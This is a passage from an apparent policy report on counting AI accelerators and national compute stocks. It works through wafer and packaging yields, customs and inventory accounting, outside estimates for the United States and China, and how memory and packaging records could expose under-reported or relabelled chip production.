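| 70% | 420,000 | 407,000 | 203,700 | 515,000 |
| 85% | 510,000 | 495,000 | 247,400 | 626,000 |

Each good die contributes about 27% more computing power in the B200 than in the H100 (2.53 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.27). Both chips are made on the same family of 5-nanometre processes, so wafer counts broken down only by process would not show this difference.

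Using the same yields for both designs flatters the B200. In its Epoch AI cost estimate, the die yield ranges from 40 to 70%, with 60% the most likely, and the packaging yield from 65 to 95%. With a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 80%, the middle of its range:

10,000 × 60 × 0.60 × 0.80 ÷ 2 = 144,000 B200s, or about 364,000 H100-equivalents

That is fewer H100-equivalents than the single-die design produces at a 70% yield. The ends of the ranges give anything from 197,000 to 505,000.

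As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, manufacturers test dies first and send only known-good ones to packaging. The two dies in a B200 therefore don't need to be side by side on the wafer, and at a 60% die yield, 60% of the dies can go to packaging. If manufacturers paired untested dies, only 36% of the pairs would work.

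The number of dies per accelerator can also be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues model packages that include spare dies in case another die fails during assembly. A package that needs four working dies but contains five uses up five good dies, so the calculation has to divide by five. Some accelerators also combine different kinds of die. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies on top of four others that handle memory and connections. A count should include only the compute dies, because including the others could count the same accelerator twice.

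### Packaging losses in multi-die accelerators

Packaging yield is harder to estimate for larger packages. Feng and Ma point out that simple multiplication does not work for a chip with several dies, because its parts are joined at different stages and what a failure destroys depends on the stage.

In their model, the packager makes the interposer, bonds the chips to it, and then bonds the interposer to the base. If the packager finds a faulty interposer before bonding the chips, it loses the interposer but no logic dies. If a later step fails, it loses the good dies too. Suppose 95% of interposers work and 97% of the assemblies survive the later steps. The packager could report a yield of 97%, or multiply the two and report 92%. Officials need the 97% figure to estimate the number of accelerators from the number of good dies.

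Each additional chip in a package also adds a chance of failure. If each chip bonds successfully 99% of the time, a package with one logic die and five memory stacks survives bonding 94% of the time, and a B200, with two logic dies and eight memory stacks, survives 90% of the time. The 99% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why larger packages can lose more dies even at the same success rate per chip.

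Packaging yields also improve with experience. Epoch AI says yields for CoWoS-L, the type of packaging used in the B200, were low at first. A change to a mask, the template for a circuit layer, resolved the problem by late 2024, and yields kept improving through 2025. In *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, Epoch AI says they are still likely to be lower than for the H100's generation. Applying a packaging yield from early production to later production would therefore undercount output.

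### Why die yields are hard to compare

The simple model's yield of 44% for a die the size of GH100 counts only dies with no fatal defects. *Floorplet* (2023), a method for arranging the dies in a package, similarly defines yield as the probability that a die works and is free of defects. Designers of AI chips can sell many dies that don't meet this standard by switching off the faulty circuitry.

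An accelerator die consists largely of identical processing blocks. The full GH100 die has 144, but an H100 uses only 132, so a die with up to 12 faulty blocks can still be used for an H100.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the repeated blocks take up 60% of the die. A defect in that area costs one block, and a defect in the other 40%, about 3.26 square centimetres, ruins the die. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre:

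Yield with spare blocks ≈ e^(−3.26 × 0.1) ≈ 72%

The average die has about half a defect in its repeated blocks, so 12 spares are almost always enough. The yield would be 67% if the blocks covered half of the die and 82% if they covered three-quarters. These figures are not measurements of GH100, but they show how the same process could have a yield far above 44%.

Spare parts have limits because, as Liu and colleagues note, a failed router, the small circuit that connects a core to the rest of the chip, can cut off a working core. Designers can add spare routers too, but each one takes up area. In their model, a chip counts as functional if it has more than a set number of working, connected parts, and the designer partly determines the yield by choosing that number.

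This also makes it risky to apply one product's yield to another. Someone who sees a 70% yield for GH100 and works backwards through the simple model would infer 0.044 defects per square centimetre, less than half the true density in the example, and would expect a 400-square-millimetre die without spare blocks to yield 84%. At the true density, it would yield 67%.

Companies can also test and count the same wafers in different ways. *Refine Chip Production Accuracy with the Gross Die Per Wafer Calculator*, a page from the yield software supplier yieldWerx, separates first-test yield from yield after retesting, and yield with spare circuits from yield without them. In *Design Dependent Process Monitoring for Wafer Manufacturing and Test Cost Reduction*, Chan, Pant and colleagues (2012) propose measuring small test structures on each wafer and discarding bad wafers before paying to test their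 dies. A company that does this could leave the discarded wafers out of its yield.

The table shows how much these choices could change the yield of a hypothetical batch of 10,000 completed wafers. The company discards 200 of them before testing the dies.

| What the company counts as yield | Dies counted as good | Dies in the total | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies without defects | 264,000 | 600,000 | 44% |
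| Dies good enough for the top product | 360,000 | 600,000 | 60% |
| Dies good enough for any product, first test | 402,000 | 600,000 | 67% |
| Dies good enough for any product, after retesting | 420,000 | 600,000 | 70% |
| The same, without the discarded wafers | 420,000 | 588,000 | 71% |

A company could truthfully report the figure in any row as its yield. Multiplying each one by 600,000 dies and a packaging yield of 97% would give between 256,000 and 416,000 accelerators, depending on the row. The company has enough good dies for 407,000.

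A simple average of monthly yields can also mislead, especially while a process is new. Suppose a fab completes 1,000 wafers in the first month of a quarter, 3,000 in the second and 6,000 in the third, and its yield rises from 50% to 60% to 70%. The three yields average 60%, but the quarter's true yield is 65% because the fab made most of its wafers when the yield was highest. At 60 dies per wafer, using 60% would miss 30,000 of the 390,000 good dies.

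### One die, several products

A count of good dies isn't enough to calculate computing power, because designers sell the same die in several grades. Nvidia makes the H100 as a module for large servers and as a card for ordinary ones. The card performs about 1,513 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, 76% as many as the module. In the batch above, 60,000 of the 420,000 good dies don't meet the requirements for the top product. If they all went into the slower cards, counting them as H100 modules would overstate the batch's total computing power by about 3.5%.

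The error can be much larger. Nvidia based the H20, which it designed to comply with US export limits, on the same GH100 die as the H100. Epoch AI's sales data imply that an H20 provides only about 0.15 H100-equivalents. If 100,000 good dies became H20s, they would provide 15,000 H100-equivalents, and an estimate that treated them as H100s would be almost seven times too high. The dies could all be equally good, so the whole difference would come from Nvidia's decision about which market to supply.

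The draft reporting form has a field for the grade at wafer test. It also needs a field for the product each die becomes, because the two can differ. A designer can sell a top-grade die as a slower product if demand for that product is stronger, but it cannot turn a die with too many faulty blocks into a top product. The grade at wafer test therefore sets an upper limit on the computing power of a batch.

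A sensible definition would be "dies accepted for packaging, by grade, after all retests". It leaves out whether a die is free of defects, which doesn't matter for computing power. It also matches a decision the company already has to make and record when it releases each die to the packager.

### What each reported figure adds

The next table uses the same invented batches to show how much each figure narrows the estimate. The fab starts 10,300 wafers and completes 10,000. The single-die accelerator has a true die yield of 70% and a true packaging yield of 97%. For the two-die accelerator, these yields are 60% and 80%.

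An official who lacks a figure has to use a range. The table uses Epoch AI's ranges for the single-die accelerator and the ranges from Epoch AI's B200 cost estimate for the two-die one. It assumes that 90 to 99% of wafers complete production. The third row allows for the die yield being about three percentage points too low or one point too high, depending on retesting and discarded wafers.

| Figures the official has | Single-die accelerators | Two-die accelerators |
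|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts for the product | 264,000–515,000 | 72,000–203,000 |
| Completed wafers | 285,000–505,000 | 78,000–200,000 |
| Completed wafers and a die yield | 382,000–424,000 | 111,000–174,000 |
| Good dies | 399,000–416,000 | 117,000–171,000 |
| Finished packages | 407,000 | 144,000 |

For the single-die accelerator, an estimate based on wafer starts is uncertain by a factor of almost two. Using completed wafers instead helps only a little, because the unknown die yield adds far more uncertainty than wafers lost during production. A reported die yield removes most of the uncertainty, and a count of good dies reduces the gap between the highest and lowest estimates to 4%.

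The estimate is less precise for the two-die accelerator. Even with an exact count of good dies, the highest estimate is 46% above the lowest because the packaging yield ranges from 65% to 95%. Officials would need the packager's count to get close to the true figure, even when the packager is abroad.

After a few quarters, a regulator would probably do better than these ranges suggest. It could see how many finished accelerators earlier batches produced per wafer and use that ratio for the next batch. It would still have difficulty with a new product, whose first wafers may have lower yields than anything in the records.

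### How well outside estimates agree

No public factory count exists to test these calculations against, but independent analysts have estimated some of the same quantities. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing its revenue from each process by an assumed price per wafer. For the 3-nanometre process in the first quarter of 2025:

$4.87 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 244,000 wafers

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated 215,000 for the same quarter. Epoch AI's estimates were higher throughout 2025:

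| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI, 3-nanometre wafers | SemiAnalysis, 3-nanometre wafers | Epoch AI higher by | Price per wafer that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI attributes the gap to its use of one price all year, while TSMC's average price probably changes with the mix of customers and versions of the process. The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's revenue figures, gives the prices needed to match SemiAnalysis. They are all above $20,000, and those for the first and third quarters are slightly above $22,000, the top of Epoch AI's range. Price alone could plausibly explain the gap, but only if Epoch AI's central price is too low in every quarter.

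The two totals for the whole year differ by about 8%, which is encouraging for a method that relies on public accounts. But both are outside estimates, so they could share an error. They also cover every product on the 3-nanometre process, including phone chips, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 use the 5-nanometre family. An 8% error in the wafer count would change an estimate of accelerators by 8%, while raising the assumed die yield from 50% to 85% would increase it by 70%.

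Estimates for individual customers agree less consistently. Analysts also count the wafers that TSMC uses for CoWoS packaging, which carry interposers instead of logic dies. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch AI estimates 187,000 of these wafers and the bank JP Morgan 192,000. For AMD in 2025, they estimate 55,000 and 52,000. For Google in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and Global Semi Research about 80,000, but JP Morgan estimates 96,000. For Google in 2024, JP Morgan's estimate of 70,000 is 37% above Epoch AI's 51,000.

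JP Morgan has not published its method, so Epoch AI cannot be certain why the estimates differ. One possible reason is that JP Morgan lists the wafers under Broadcom, which helps Google produce its chips but also works on chips for other customers, such as Meta. Officials would have the same problem if a foundry named only Broadcom as its customer. The form would have to name both the company that placed the order and the company whose accelerator uses the dies.

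## Estimating a country's stock of AI computing power

A government that knows how much computing power its fabs produced last year still doesn't know how much the country has. To find out, it can draw up a balance for a fixed period, such as a year:

Closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements

The stock covers every AI accelerator in the country, whoever owns or rents it. All terms are in H100-equivalents, and one year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock. Domestic fab records provide most of the data for one term and some of the data for another.

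| Term | What domestic fab records add | What else officials need |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Little, unless the records go back several years | A survey of data centers, or past sales |
| Domestic production | Good dies for each product | Packagers' counts of finished accelerators |
| Imports | Nothing about chips made abroad | Customs entries and sales records |
| Exports | Dies that the fab sends to another country | Customs filings for finished accelerators and servers |
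| Retirements | Nothing | Data-center asset registers |

Tariff codes are too broad for customs data to show how many AI chips a country imports and exports. According to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, an overview of trade statistics, the codes cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies and cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. Published series, such as the Federal Reserve (2026) figures for AI-related imports, also give monthly values rather than numbers of chips.

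The value of a shipment is a poor guide to its computing power. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $1 billion buys 40,000 H100s, about 27,000 B200s (equivalent to 68,000 H100s in computing power), or about 83,000 H20s (equivalent to 12,500 H100s). A customs form requiring the model and number of accelerators in each server would solve this problem. Importers could provide this information, since companies applying for export licences already have to add up the TPP of the chips in an item.

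### How much American fabs contribute

TSMC's fab in Phoenix, Arizona, makes logic dies for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, such as the B200. Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Successfully Ships First Batch* reported in 2025 that the first batch was 20,000 wafers for Nvidia, AMD and Apple combined. Intel and Samsung also make advanced chips in the United States, but Epoch AI treats TSMC as the maker of the logic dies for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest American accelerator designers.

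Reports disagree on the Arizona fab's current output, and the clearest figures are older plans. According to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites*, the fab would start with 10,000 wafers a month on a 4-nanometre process and reach 20,000 at full capacity. The starting rate is 30,000 wafers a quarter, about 5% of the 576,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC made on the 5-nanometre family in the last quarter of 2025.

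If a third of the 30,000 wafers carry B200 dies, those 10,000 wafers provide about 364,000 H100-equivalents at the yields in the earlier B200 example. Epoch AI's sales estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to just under 4 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If about 72% of them went to the United States, the Arizona dies would account for roughly an eighth of the American total, or almost 40% if every wafer carried B200 dies. The mix of products matters more than any other unknown in this rough calculation, and the fab's records include it.

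Even so, none of these dies becomes an accelerator in Arizona. The trade news site I-Connect007 reported in autumn 2025 that all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan. Amkor, an American packaging company, was building a plant in Arizona that would probably open in 2027 or 2028. Reports from 2026 are weaker sources but support the same conclusion. Borecraft's *TSMC's Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, says the wafers were still being flown to Taiwan in May. In June, Miller's *TSMC and Amkor Technology Forge Partnership for Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) reported that the two companies had concluded a ten-year memorandum on packaging and testing in Peoria, Arizona.

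### Dies that leave and come back

Packaging abroad makes it easy to count a chip twice or not at all. Suppose an American fab makes 100,000 good dies for a single-die accelerator and sends them all to Taiwan. The packager turns them into 97,000 accelerators, of which 60,000 go to the United States and 37,000 to other countries. The American stock has grown by 60,000, but officials could get other answers:

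| Counting method | Production | Exports | Imports | Added to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count dies as production and accelerators as imports, but ignore exported dies | 100,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| Count dies as production and as exports, and accelerators as imports | 100,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Count only finished accelerators | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Count only finished accelerators, but leave out imports that contain American dies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

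The error in the first row could easily happen by accident. A bare die has no performance rating, so an export filing for wafers may not include computing power. The accelerators made from those wafers come back months later inside servers, under another tariff code and perhaps another company's name. The error in the last row would occur if officials treated the returning chips as American goods they had already counted.

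Counting only finished accelerators is the safer method, because a die without memory can't do the work of an accelerator. It also avoids having to assign a country to accelerators with more than one die, since a packager could pair an Arizona die with one from Taiwan. But until a US plant packages accelerators in volume, this method puts domestic production in the balance close to zero, however many dies Arizona makes. The fab's records would then help mainly as a check on imports. If customs recorded 120,000 arrivals of an accelerator whose dies came only from the 100,000 in the example, at least one of the two figures would have to be wrong.

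### Taiwan, China and countries without an advanced fab

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI logic dies and packages them at home, so its factory records cover far more computing power than the island keeps. Suppose it produces 10.0 million H100-equivalents in a year and exports 9.8 million, and each figure is accurate to 3%. The difference is 0.2 million, but the combined error is about 0.4 million, so the calculation can't show whether Taiwan's stock rose or fell. A direct count of accelerators in its data centers would work much better. The factory records could still help other governments, because they cover the production of most of the world's AI chips.

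A country without an advanced fab produces no AI chips, so its stock depends on imports, re-exports and how long the chips last. It can still host a lot of computing power. In the Malaysian state of Johor, for example, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a large cluster with Oracle, an American cloud company. A count by territory assigns those chips to Malaysia.

China lies between the two. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the country's computing power source by source:

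| Source | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users rent or control remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate for the same newsletter, based on what Chinese AI models need for training and use, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

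Excluding the chips abroad leaves a stock of about 1.8 million on Chinese territory. Chinese companies' chips make up half of that, so even perfect records from every Chinese fab would cover at most half of the stock. The true share is probably lower, because some dies in Chinese accelerators reportedly came from TSMC.

Smuggled chips are the hardest imports to estimate. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news broke of an alleged plot by executives of Supermicro, a server maker, to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million were smuggled in total through 2025, with a median of 660,000.

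Smuggled chips can make one country's estimate too high and another's too low. A server that enters one country legally and then leaves without an export filing is still counted there, but may not be counted where it ends up.

### Chips that are finished, sold or waiting

Many of the wafers that leave a fab in November don't become accelerators until after the new year. Epoch AI assumes a 10-week lag between a completed logic wafer and the sale. Because a quarter has 13 weeks, it assigns 10/13 (77%) of the logic wafers behind each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. For memory and packaging, it assumes an eight-week lag and assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter. It dates logic by completed wafers because TSMC reports its revenue by process when it ships them.

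Counting computing power when a wafer is finished, rather than when the accelerators are delivered, overstates the stock, and faster growth makes the error larger. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with 3.3-fold a year for the whole period since 2022. At 2.5-fold growth, if a fab finishes wafers for 1.00 million H100-equivalents in a year, its chips account for only about 0.84 million in accelerators delivered that year. This 16% difference is far larger than the few percent by which good factory and packaging records might be wrong. Recording finished dies and unfinished packages on separate lines would prevent the overstatement.

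Finished accelerators can also remain unsold. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses, Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia completed 82% of them in the first three quarters of the year, although it describes the timing as very uncertain. Export controls left Nvidia with another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, most of which Epoch AI thinks were complete by March 2025.

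The two stockpiles hold nearly the same number of chips, but the H200s amount to about 700,000 H100-equivalents and the H20s to only 90,000 to 105,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that assigns the world's accelerators to companies, leaves out unsold inventory, which a balance built from factory and packaging records would include.

Unsold chips should count toward the stock of the country where they are stored, but they should be listed separately because they can move quickly. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. If Nvidia had shipped all 700,000 H200s in its inventory, computing power in China would have risen by more than a third, with no change in that quarter's wafer production anywhere.

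Sold chips may not be in use yet. Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server maker rather than the company that will run the chips. Epoch AI notes that installation can then take weeks or months. For a national estimate, the delay matters most when the server maker is in another country, because the sales record then gives the wrong country as well as the wrong date.

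Accounting calendars add a smaller error. Epoch AI estimates 2025 production using Nvidia's inventory from late January 2026, which reflects almost four weeks of the new year. A reporting law could avoid this error by requiring every company to state its inventory on the same day.

### How long accelerators last

Epoch AI estimates that accelerators typically last three to six years but does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Its data show sales of about 280,000 H100-equivalents in 2022, mostly Nvidia A100s. If all of those chips had been retired by the end of 2025, the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents would fall by only 1.4%.

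If growth in sales slows, old chips will make up much more of the total. The table shows the share of all computing power ever sold that would be more than three or six years old, if annual sales had grown steadily for a long time:

| Growth in annual sales | More than three years old | More than six years old |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold every year | 6% | 0.4% |
| Doubling every year | 12.5% | 1.6% |
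| Doubling every two years | 35% | 12.5% |

At the current pace of sales growth, a government's estimate of its stock would change by about 6% if it assumed that chips last six years instead of three. If sales doubled only every two years, this assumption would matter far more, and the government would need records from data centers.

Those records would have to show what happened to each chip. A company may unplug an accelerator and store it, which keeps it in the country's stock, or sell it abroad, which makes it an export. Chips also fail at different rates depending on how hard their owners run them. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract failed chips either, which by itself makes its Chinese total somewhat too high.

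### What outside estimates show

No country requires the records needed for a full balance, but outside researchers have estimated the world stock and how part of it is distributed. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from AI computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It uses comments in Nvidia's earnings reports to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to get an approximate number sold.

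Prices cause much of the uncertainty. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had earned $100 billion from four million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean five million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

Huang's figures also allow a test of the whole method. He said that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million:

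| | Nvidia's figures | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| All chips | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Computing power, at 2.53 H100-equivalents per Blackwell | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The model does well for an estimate based on public accounts, but its errors cancel out more in the chip count than in computing power, because it undercounts the more powerful chips. Huang said six million Blackwells because he counted each of the two dies in a package as a chip, so taking his number literally would overestimate Nvidia's Blackwell output by a factor of two.

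Companies that design chips for their own use publish less, and the estimates for them change more. When Amazon disclosed figures for its Trainium2 accelerator, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million. In January, it raised its estimate for Google's accelerators, called TPUs, by 5% in units but 36% in computing power, because it had assumed too slow a switch to newer models. A mandatory report that listed production by model would settle both the number of chips and the mix of models.

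Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of the world total used incomplete data for the last months of 2025. Later figures raised the end-2025 total from more than 15 million H100-equivalents to about 20 million. If additions have kept up the 2.5-fold annual pace, the total would have roughly doubled by the end of September 2026, so any published figure goes out of date within months.

It is clearer who owns AI chips than where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigned 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because by ChinaTalk's count China bought about 1.5 million H20s alone, more than the 1.12 million assigned to it.

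Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents. These figures don't measure any country's stock, because American cloud companies also build data centers abroad. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that held only 15% of the world total, although it had looked only for large ones.

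Even careful accounts can count the same chips twice. Until April 2026, the ownership data included Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other". Epoch AI (2026) says the mistake inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. A national balance that took some imports from customs data and others from company reports could count chips twice in the same way.

Companies also use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very few of them and rented the rest from cloud companies.

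The best public figures by country come from a newer Epoch AI database, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI's overview page *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Applying these shares to the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives roughly 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China. The Chinese figure is close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's numbers imply for Chinese territory, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because they share some of Epoch AI's sales data.

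### A worked balance

The following balance is for an invented country that makes and packages its own logic dies. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Term | Amount | Error | Error in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 5.0 | ±20% | ±1.0 |
| Domestic production | +1.0 | ±3% | ±0.03 |
| Imports | +3.0 | ±10% | ±0.3 |
| Exports | −0.4 | not estimated | – |
| Retirements | −0.3 | not estimated | – |
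| Closing stock | 8.3 | ±13% | ±1.0 |

If the errors are independent, some will be too high while others are too low, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.0² + 0.03² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04

The country has between about 7.3 and 9.3 million H100-equivalents. The opening stock accounts for 92% of the sum of squared errors, imports for 8% and domestic production for less than 0.1%. If officials had estimated the opening stock and imports from the same assumed chip prices, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction, and the total error could reach 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

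Changing one term at a time shows where better data would help:

| Improvement | Error in the closing stock |
|---|---|
| None | ±1.04 |
| Exact count of domestic production | ±1.04 |
| Imports accurate to 5% instead of 10% | ±1.01 |
| Opening stock accurate to 10% instead of 20% | ±0.58 |
| Opening stock accurate to 5% | ±0.39 |

In the first year, an exact factory count would not visibly reduce the error in the total, and a much less accurate count would add little to it. If officials knew only wafer starts, and uncertain yields left a 30% error in their estimate of domestic production, the total error would be about 1.09 million. A survey of the country's largest data centers would be a better first investment.

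The 3% figure depends on counting each accelerator once and at the right time. If the country sent all its dies abroad for packaging and counted them both as production and as imports, the closing stock would be 1.0 million too high, as large an error as the one in the opening stock. Recording production when the wafers were finished would add about 0.19 million (1.0 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.19).

The figure for retirements is also an assumption. If sales had grown 2.5-fold a year, about 0.5 million accelerators would have been retired with a lifetime of exactly three years, and about 0.03 million with a lifetime of six years. An error of ±0.25 million in this figure would raise the total error only from 1.04 to 1.07 million.

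An error in the opening stock matters less as the stock grows. Suppose that in the second year every flow is 2.5 times as large, so the country produces 2.5 million, imports 7.5 million, exports 1.0 million and retires 0.75 million. Its stock grows to about 16.6 million, and the original error of 1.0 million in the opening stock is now only 6% of the total. If customs figures are wrong by 10% in the same direction in both years, total imports are off by 1.05 million, slightly more than the error in the opening stock. From then on, better import records would improve the estimate more than another survey of the chips the country had at the start.

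## Checking the reports for errors and false entries

A balance of production, imports and exports depends on accurate reports, and a fab's report can be wrong in three ways. The company may make an honest mistake, such as counting a lot twice. It may deliberately report fewer AI chips than it made. Or it may report every chip correctly but name the wrong customer, perhaps because the customer lied to it. Officials need different evidence in each case. For example, checking the totals can expose a typing error but not a false customer name, because the totals would still be correct.

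### Honest mistakes

Officials can find some mistakes from the reports alone. The draft reporting form lists opening stock, output, deliveries, scrap and closing stock, so an error in any of them stops the figures adding up. Officials can also compare two companies' records of the same delivery. Suppose a fab reports sending 400,000 dies to a packager, which reports receiving 385,000. If the other 15,000 were in transit when the quarter ended, the packager's figure will be 15,000 higher than the fab's in the next quarter. If somebody has lost or diverted the dies, the gap will remain.

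A mistaken definition is harder to spot. A company that books slow but working dies as scrap will do so every quarter, and its sums will still balance. An auditor could find the problem by choosing random lots from the production-tracking log and tracing each one through the wafer map and the packaging records. If the company has recorded 5% of its lots wrongly, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of those lots.

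These checks would not stop a company that wanted to hide output. To conceal 1,000 wafers, it could leave them out of its counts of wafers started, wafers completed, good dies and deliveries, and the figures would still balance. It could also report the wafers but describe the dies as phone chips, so that even the site total was right. To find either kind of falsification, officials need records that the company doesn't control.

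Detailed reports help even when they are false, because each added detail can conflict with someone else's documents. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives an example from Syria, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspected of building a secret reactor. Syria told the agency that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

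### Packaging and memory records

For AI chips, the most useful outside records come from packagers and memory makers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, but about 87% of its CoWoS packaging and 90% of the HBM market. TSMC made roughly 3.4 million wafers on its 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre families that year, so about 345,000 of them were for these designers' accelerators. If the reports left out a tenth of those, total reported wafer starts would fall by only 1%, which ordinary changes in demand for phone chips would hide. If the fab relabelled the wafers instead, the total would not change at all. However, the chips from those wafers would use about 9% of all CoWoS packaging and 9% of all HBM.

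The exact shares depend on the method. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates accelerators' share at about 12% for logic and more than 90% for both packaging and memory. It assumes that fabs make the logic dies 16 weeks, rather than 10, before the accelerator ships. With either method, accelerators account for a small part of the logic wafer count and most of the packaging and memory.

Memory makers' records are a better check on TSMC's wafer reports than CoWoS packaging records. TSMC also does the packaging, so it could falsify both sets of records to match. The memory makers are separate companies with their own books and auditors.

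The comparison is simple if the memory makers report their deliveries by customer. Suppose a designer reports 400,000 finished H100s in a year. Each has five HBM stacks, so at a packaging yield of 97% the packager would have used about 2.06 million. If the memory makers report delivering 2.6 million stacks for this designer, about 540,000 are unexplained, enough for another 104,000 H100s. The designer may have the extra stacks in a warehouse, where an official can count them.

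Such stocks can be large. In January 2026, Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80% of this inventory was for data-center chips and that about half of that share was HBM. This would be about $1.4 billion of memory, or 13% of global HBM sales in the previous quarter. If a test ignored opening and closing stocks, Nvidia would appear to be hiding chips whenever its stocks grew.

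The memory figures have already revealed a real gap. Epoch AI subtracts the four designers' estimated use from the estimated world supply and calls the remainder "Other". For HBM, the remainder rose to 36% of supply in the last quarter of 2024, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion, then fell to 15% in the next quarter. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone sent them about 7 million stacks that month, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion.

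Epoch AI could explain this gap because reporters and analysts had already written about the stockpiling. The number alone could also have meant unused capacity, purchases by designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, or an error in its model. Epoch AI trusts annual remainders more than quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when it assumes each chip used its memory. For early 2025, for example, it estimated that the four designers used 99% of the CoWoS supply, and in a fair share of its simulations they used more packaging than existed.

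How much a company could hide also depends on how tight the market is. In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers used about 97% of the HBM supply by value, leaving roughly $340 million of an $11.2 billion market. At about $3,200 of memory per B200, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate of its production cost, this would be enough for about 105,000 more B200s. That is a rough upper limit on how many a company could hide. The logic figures give no useful limit because about 90% of the advanced wafers go to other products.

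Memory records can also show that a die count is too high. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), forecast that SMIC, China's largest foundry, would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and almost 500,000 of the earlier 910B. But it forecast shipments of only 805,000 accelerators, including those with dies from TSMC, because Huawei would not have enough memory. An official who looked only at logic dies would have counted almost twice as many accelerators.

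A company could avoid the memory test by building accelerators with ordinary memory, though Patel and colleagues consider these unsuitable for running leading language models at scale. It could also disguise the memory. The same article describes suppliers that sent HBM to China inside nonworking chips, apparently so that buyers could recover it. Deliveries of HBM for packages with little computing power therefore deserve a closer look.

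### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

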